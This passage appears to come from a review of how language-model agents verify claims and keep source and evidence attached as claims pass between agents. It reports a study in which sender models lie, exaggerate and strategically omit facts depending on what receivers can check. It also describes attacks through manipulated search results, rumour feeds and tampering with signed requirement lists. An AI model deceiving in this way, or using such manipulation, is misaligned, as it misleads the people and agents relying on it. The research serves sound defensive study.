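Checks by language models cost more and usually produce more false alarms than checks by code. *Sherlock* (2025) found that adding one verifier to one output could take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much as having no verifier. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite a study called MIRROR, in which a language-model judge used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a check by code. The judge also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless messages.

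The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to a claim after it is accepted. The verifier in *MemGuard* (2026) helps decide which experiences an agent should store and reuse. Wrongly rejecting an experience deprives the agent of a useful lesson, but wrongly accepting one may lead it to repeat the mistake every time it consults its memory. *MemGuard* therefore applies a second set of rules, based on the verifier's confidence and any conflicting evidence. With a weaker verifier, these rules held back 38 of the 60 experiences that it had wrongly accepted.

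### Why a checker can share the author's error

If a model wrongly believes a medicine is safe during pregnancy, it may say so, and will then find the claim plausible when it checks. A second copy has the same false belief, so its approval adds little evidence.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They used verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. If a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If another checker accepts the same 54 but also 32 wrong answers, only 63% are right, a gain of 3 points. In Bayesian terms, approval from the first checker has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, compared with 1.13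 for the second.

Models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, such as another size of Qwen. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, and it helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike. Better problem-solvers were no better at improving their own answers, perhaps because many of them already check their work as they write. Qwen3, one of the newer models tested, showed signs of this checking in 96% of its answers.

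Favouritism toward a familiar name can't explain all of this. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written each answer. Models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

How much a check helps also depends on the type of task. A model can check a completed Sudoku row by row without knowing how to solve it, so the check doesn't depend on whatever the author got wrong. But checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found larger gains for mathematics and logic than for factual recall.

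A checker from another model family still has to be competent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, marked nearly everything as correct, regardless of which model had written it.

Asking a model to check and correct its own work can make the work worse. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that one round of self-checking and correction turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Training can help, though. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and also at checking another model's solutions.

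Shared evidence causes the same problem as shared beliefs. When manipulated search results had misled a model, Chen, Ren and colleagues asked it to rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1. Its ratings averaged 0.61, while a separate auditor gave the same answers 0.30. When the model had resisted the manipulation, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. A developer should therefore choose a checker from a different model family and, where possible, have it find its own evidence.

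### Senders who know what can be checked

An agent that wants to persuade another can adapt its message to the checks it expects. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk, set in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts, such as a car's mileage and condition, and decides which to mention and whether to tell the truth. Half of the facts can be verified, but the receiver can make only two to eight checks. It then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. The sender gains from a favourable impression and is penalised if a check exposes a lie.

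The researchers varied the verification rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver could verify nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full verification and least accurate under none.

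Doubting everything was also a poor strategy. GPT-5 mini disbelieved true statements more often than Grok or Gemini 3 Flash in the same role. Grok judged messages well but paid for too many checks. When the researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of fact and suggested a limit, its checking costs in the larger game fell by 18.7% and its judgments were no worse.

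Omissions are hard to catch because the message contains no false claim to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could spot a missing step in a chain of reasoning. Models caught 31% of omissions when told only to look for errors. They caught 79% when given a list of error types, with false alarms on 20% of sound chains, and 90% when told to look specifically for omissions, with false alarms on 50%. At these rates, if 100 of every 1,000 messages omitted something important, a model given the list would correctly flag 79 messages and wrongly flag 180. A model told to look for omissions would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 450. If a developer knows in advance which facts matter, it may be simpler to require the sender to fill in a fixed list, so the receiver can see what is missing.

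## Keeping source and evidence attached as claims pass between agents

A claim is easier to check when its source and evidence come with it, but summaries often leave both out. Suppose a search agent finds a trade newsletter reporting that a company will close its Leeds factory, and a local newspaper article that rewords the newsletter's story. The agent writes, "Several reports indicate that the Leeds factory will close." The next agent can't tell who first made the claim, whether anyone gave evidence for it, or that both reports have the same origin.

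### What a summary leaves out

Later agents can seldom recover this information from the text alone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested methods for identifying which agent wrote each part of a finished text. One method, which looks for changes in vocabulary, scored 0.556 at best, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.306 when six agents had worked in a chain.

Summaries also drop doubts and conditions. An agent may write "June" for a closing date whether it has confirmed the date or guessed it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a fault of the usual message formats, which pass on an agent's decision without the uncertainty behind it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which summaries kept facts but dropped the limits on how agents could use them. In another study they cite, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85%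 when one agent delegated work to others.

When several summaries agree, a reader may not notice that they rest on the same evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that shared a feed containing material for a rumour. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% whether the agents voted or a judge reviewed their reports, even though the judge could read the original material.

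Software can't reliably detect that reports share an origin by comparing their wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a standard detector of near-duplicate news articles, which linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. Three language models then each reworded 200 articles, and the detector linked none of these rewrites to their originals. A test based on the names in each article recognised most of the rewrites, but only 17% of the real news articles that drew on the same source. An agent that rewrites a report therefore needs to record where the report came from.

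*Where did you get that?* (2025), a paper on summaries for analysts, explores a method that first selects sentences from the documents and then paraphrases them. Software can then link each summary sentence to its source passage more easily than if a model had written the summary from scratch.

A list of everything the agent read would be less useful than a record of the evidence for each claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory may cause the agent to act, but the entry isn't evidence for anything. Its review of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from evidence to final output.

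### The original source and the relaying agent

In the Leeds example, the newsletter is the original source and the search agent is the relaying agent. The newsletter's grade should depend on how often its reports prove true, and the search agent's on how often it passes on what it read without changing the meaning. These skills are different because a model can copy the newsletter's claim perfectly without knowing anything about manufacturing, and a well-informed model may "correct" the claim and pass on its own opinion under the newsletter's name.

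A single grade for the newsletter and the search agent would put blame in the wrong place. If the newsletter wrote that the factory "may close" and the agent dropped the "may", the newsletter would be marked down for a false claim it didn't make. The agent's reputation wouldn't suffer, and it could make the same mistake with the next source.

In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes a separate grade for everyone who handled a claim. The idea comes from the Islamic study of hadith, which are reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. Scholars graded each person in the chain that had passed a report down to them, and judged the report's content separately. Raja's system keeps one table of claims, each with its chain, and another that grades every source, program and model by subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

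In this system, a chain is generally rated no higher than its weakest member, and a chain with a missing step is rated weak. A separate check classifies the claim's content as consistent with other information, contradicted by it, or unverifiable. The two results together determine what happens next. For example, a contradicted claim from an excellent chain goes to a human reviewer, much as an A5 rating calls for an inquiry.

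The weakest-link rule can overstate the reliability of long chains. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time, and each of three agents independently passes on a claim unchanged 95% of the time. The claim arrives true and unchanged only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), although every link is 95% reliable. Raja uses broad grades instead of probabilities, but acknowledges a similar problem when a claim passes through the same error-prone step twice.

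Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with two simulated text-extraction programs and two simulated models that corrupted claims at different rates. The system withheld all 4,057 claims whose chain included a rejected member, and none of the claims it released contained a planted error. But in the main comparison it released only 4.8% of the claims, because its content check couldn't judge most ordinary prose. It also never graded the worst program, which corrupted 18% of its claims. Raja says the grading data had too few of that program's claims, which is surprising because the experiment assigned programs to claims at random.

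### Passing unsupported claims through five agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how claims change along a chain of agents, with and without a record of their support. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that Wikipedia has too little evidence to confirm or refute. Each claim passed through five agents. Each agent was asked to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received new evidence for checking the claim.

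In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other version, each agent received a structured record of the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the earlier handovers. It then had to return all of this as JSON, a format that puts each item in a named field.

The agents ran on five small open-weight models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Some pipelines used one model in all five positions, and their results are averages over the five models. A mixed pipeline used all five models in the order listed. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times, and the percentages for the mixed pipeline are consistent with a set of 500 claims.

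Another language model compared each output with the original claim. It called them equivalent if each implied the other. Cao and Dou also measured the share of each output's statements that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. The table gives the results after the fifth agent:

| Result | One model, text only | One model, records | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, records |
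|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original kept, information added | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Only part of the original kept | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Original contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Original lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share of the output | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

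Without records, more than half of the average output from the mixed pipeline was unsupported additions. In a fifth of the runs, the last agent contradicted the original claim, although nobody had found any evidence against it. (Some of these contradictions may have been true, since the original claims were not necessarily correct.)

The poor result for the mixed pipeline doesn't show that mixing models is harmful. The share of equivalent outputs was still 79.27% after Llama, the third model, and fell to 41.60% after Mistral. Mistral may have been bad at relaying text in general, or it may have done worse because three other models had already rewritten the text. Cao and Dou tested only one order of models, so they could not separate these explanations.

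Mistral also damaged the records. It kept the claim's meaning in 95.80% of cases, but only 64.60% of its outputs passed every check on the accompanying information. Granite, the next model in the chain, passed the checks 99.93% of the time, because each agent's output only had to match the information that agent had received. The high final score therefore doesn't show that the records stayed intact through the whole chain. A developer should compare the last record with the first, or have ordinary software carry the fields that no agent needs to change.

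### How much of the gain came from the records

Cao and Dou changed both the information agents returned and its format. They did not test agents returning JSON without the source and evidence, so the format may explain part of the gain. Agents may copy a claim into a labelled field but rephrase and embellish it in free text.

The results after the first agent make this more plausible. When one model filled every position, with records 98.07% of outputs were already equivalent at that point, against 74.73% without. This gap of 23 points, out of the final 34, appeared before any agent had passed a summary to another, so most of the gain came from how a single agent handled its prompt. In the mixed pipeline, the gap was only 6 points after the first agent and 64 after the last, but each agent there also received the structured format.

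Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested message formats that carried no information about sources. Agents passed on messages containing twelve facts, rewriting them six times. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts fell between the first and sixth rewritings by 21.8 percentage points in free prose, but by only 4.7 in JSON with fixed fields.

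JSON started at a disadvantage because the small model lost facts when it first converted the prose. After six rewritings, about 75% of the facts survived in JSON. Prose did at least as well, at 82%, when the agents were told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A fixed format and a plain instruction can each preserve claims without including any information about their source.

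The instruction to be as accurate as possible matters elsewhere too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed along a story, but without this instruction, and the story changed significantly faster. Cao and Dou's text-only agents had no such instruction, so they were a weak comparison for a carefully designed record.

A better experiment would test free text and JSON, each with and without the source and evidence, and give every agent the same instruction to preserve the claim. Comparing the two JSON conditions would show the effect of including the source and evidence.

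### Faithful copies of false claims

Passing on an unsupported claim accurately doesn't make it true. In Cao and Dou's experiment, a 97% success rate means nearly all the unsupported claims reached the end intact. This is useful only if the reader also receives the warning about their support and takes it into account. Zeng replaced a correct name with a false one halfway along each chain, and the false name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. True names were preserved at about the same rate.

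Rewriting sometimes removes errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), chains of larger models, including GPT-5.3, passed answers from one agent to the next. The average hallucination score, a measure of factual inconsistency, fell from 0.422 after the first of three agents to 0.272 after the last, though each handover also slightly reduced factual consistency on another measure. An agent that may only copy claims cannot correct mistakes. It would be better to let the agent add a proposed correction beside the original claim, so that a reader can see both.

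Cao and Dou did not test separate grades for the source and the claim. Their records included a source but no estimate of its reliability, and every claim had too little evidence. So the experiment can't show whether agents would treat a well-supported claim differently from a weak one, or whether the final reader would believe the right claims.

### Whether readers use the information

Some models do respond when they learn that reports share an origin. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, supported by three identical reports from different outlets. They then added a table that listed the original source of every report, which was the same wire story. The models accepted these shares of the false claims:

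| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 42% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most use of the table, but it overreacted. Three copies should be as convincing as a single report, which the model accepted 64% of the time, but it rejected nearly everything, as if a shared source were evidence against the claim. phi4 hardly reacted. The table lists each report's source but leaves the model to work out what a shared origin implies.

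Accurate information about an answer's origin does not always help. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, had a model combine three agents' opinions on 15 tasks, and another model scored the results out of 10. The average score was 7.85 without information about the agents' confidence, 7.65 with it, and 6.85 when one agent's message falsely claimed 99% confidence and a successful check. With so few tasks and such varied scores, even the drop to 6.85 could be due to chance, but *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Random confidence values misled the next agent, while marking the field "unavailable" did not reduce its accuracy. Both changes worsened the Brier scores of that agent's own answers.

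Agents may also believe a false statement about where a claim came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the source is real. A digital signature can protect a record from later changes. In one of Chen, Zhu and colleagues' tests, an attacker altered lists of user requirements as they passed between agents, and the agents' decisions broke the requirements 79 percentage points more often when the lists were unsigned than when they were signed. But when the attacker added one line before the agent signed the list, the signature protected the altered version, and unsafe decisions by Qwen3-8B agents rose from 14.6% to 37.5%.

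### A message record and its correction

A record for the Leeds claim needs only a few fields. In this example, the newsletter has been right about 18 of 20 earlier closures, so a checking agent gives it a B. The columns show the record after each of two handovers and after a correction:

| Field | Search agent to analyst agent | Analyst agent to briefing agent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company will close its Leeds factory in June | Same | Same |
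| Original source | Trade newsletter, 2 March | Same | Same |
| Relaying agent | Search agent | Search agent, then analyst agent | Same |
| Evidence | Newsletter's exact words; company's falling orders | Adds local newspaper article, marked "independent" | Article now marked "based on newsletter" |
| Source estimate | B | B | B |
| Claim estimate | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater | Checking agent | Checking agent | Human editor |
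| Date | 3 March | 4 March | 9 March |

The search agent copies the newsletter's claim, and the checking agent grades it 2 because it fits the company's falling orders but is unconfirmed. The analyst agent then finds the newspaper article. Because the article is worded differently, the checking agent wrongly treats it as independent and raises the claim's grade to 1. The newsletter stays at B, since one confirmed report hardly changes its track record. The briefing agent receives the record and describes the closure as "confirmed".

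Five days later, an editor learns that the newspaper had only reworded the newsletter's story, and changes the claim's grade back to 2. The newsletter keeps its B because it did nothing wrong, but the mistake goes on the checking agent's record. The system can then trace the claim through the handovers to the briefing agent, which replaces "confirmed" with "reported by a usually reliable trade newsletter". If the agents had passed on only text, the editor would have had to search every later document for sentences that relied on the false confirmation.

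The correction should be a new entry that replaces the old one without deleting it, so people can see what information the briefing agent had on 4 March. Raja's table of claims has fields for this. The relaying agents' grades belong in a separate table, as in Raja's system, because they change over time and apply to many claims.

A developer could use likelihood ratios instead of Admiralty grades. Either way, the claim estimate should leave out the source's past record, to avoid the overlap between the scales that Irwin and Mandel criticised.

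A blank evidence field may mean that nobody looked for evidence, or that someone looked and found none. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives the rule that a missing record should not be read as a record that something is absent. The evidence field should distinguish the two cases with entries such as "not checked" and "none found".

Other systems already use parts of such a record. In *TumorBoard* (2026), a system for decisions about brain cancer, each message lists the claim, its evidence, the agent's confidence and any conflicting claims. The system also rejects circular support, in which a claim serves as evidence for itself. This rule would stop the search agent from counting the finished briefing as another confirmation of the closure.

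*The Civilization Framework* (2026) attaches a source, a verification status and a confidence grade to each claim, with an instruction to treat the claim as a hypothesis. For important judgments, it also seals the sender's evidence and conclusion until the receiver has investigated the question and recorded its own view. Sealing them keeps the receiver from simply adopting the sender's opinion, but the process takes much more time than reading a summary, so the framework reserves it for rare cases.

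### Admiralty grades that software can read

MISP, a platform on which organisations share information about cyberattacks, supports the two Admiralty grades as separate tags. Its page on the *Admiralty Scale* lists `admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"` for a usually reliable source. A second tag grades the claim, such as `admiralty-scale:information-credibility="2"`. Organisations can keep the tags to themselves or share them with the data.

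*MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) also gives each grade a number from 0 to 100 for scoring and filtering. A and 1 get 100, C and 3 get 50, and E and 5 get 0. F and 6 also get 50, so an unknown source no longer ranks below a known fabricator, but a program that reads only the number can't distinguish an unknown source from a fairly reliable one. If the program averages the two numbers, A5, E1, C3 and F6 all come out at 50. In *MISP Taxonomies*, a message to a standards mailing list, Cridland (2016) objected to converting the two grades into a single confidence score.

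The tags could fill the two estimate fields in the Leeds record, but they don't identify the rater, the evidence or the agents that relayed the claim. The format also allows only one value on each scale. When the editor changed the claim's rating from 1 to 2, the new tag would replace the old one, and the briefing agent's reason for writing "confirmed" would be lost unless the system stored it elsewhere.
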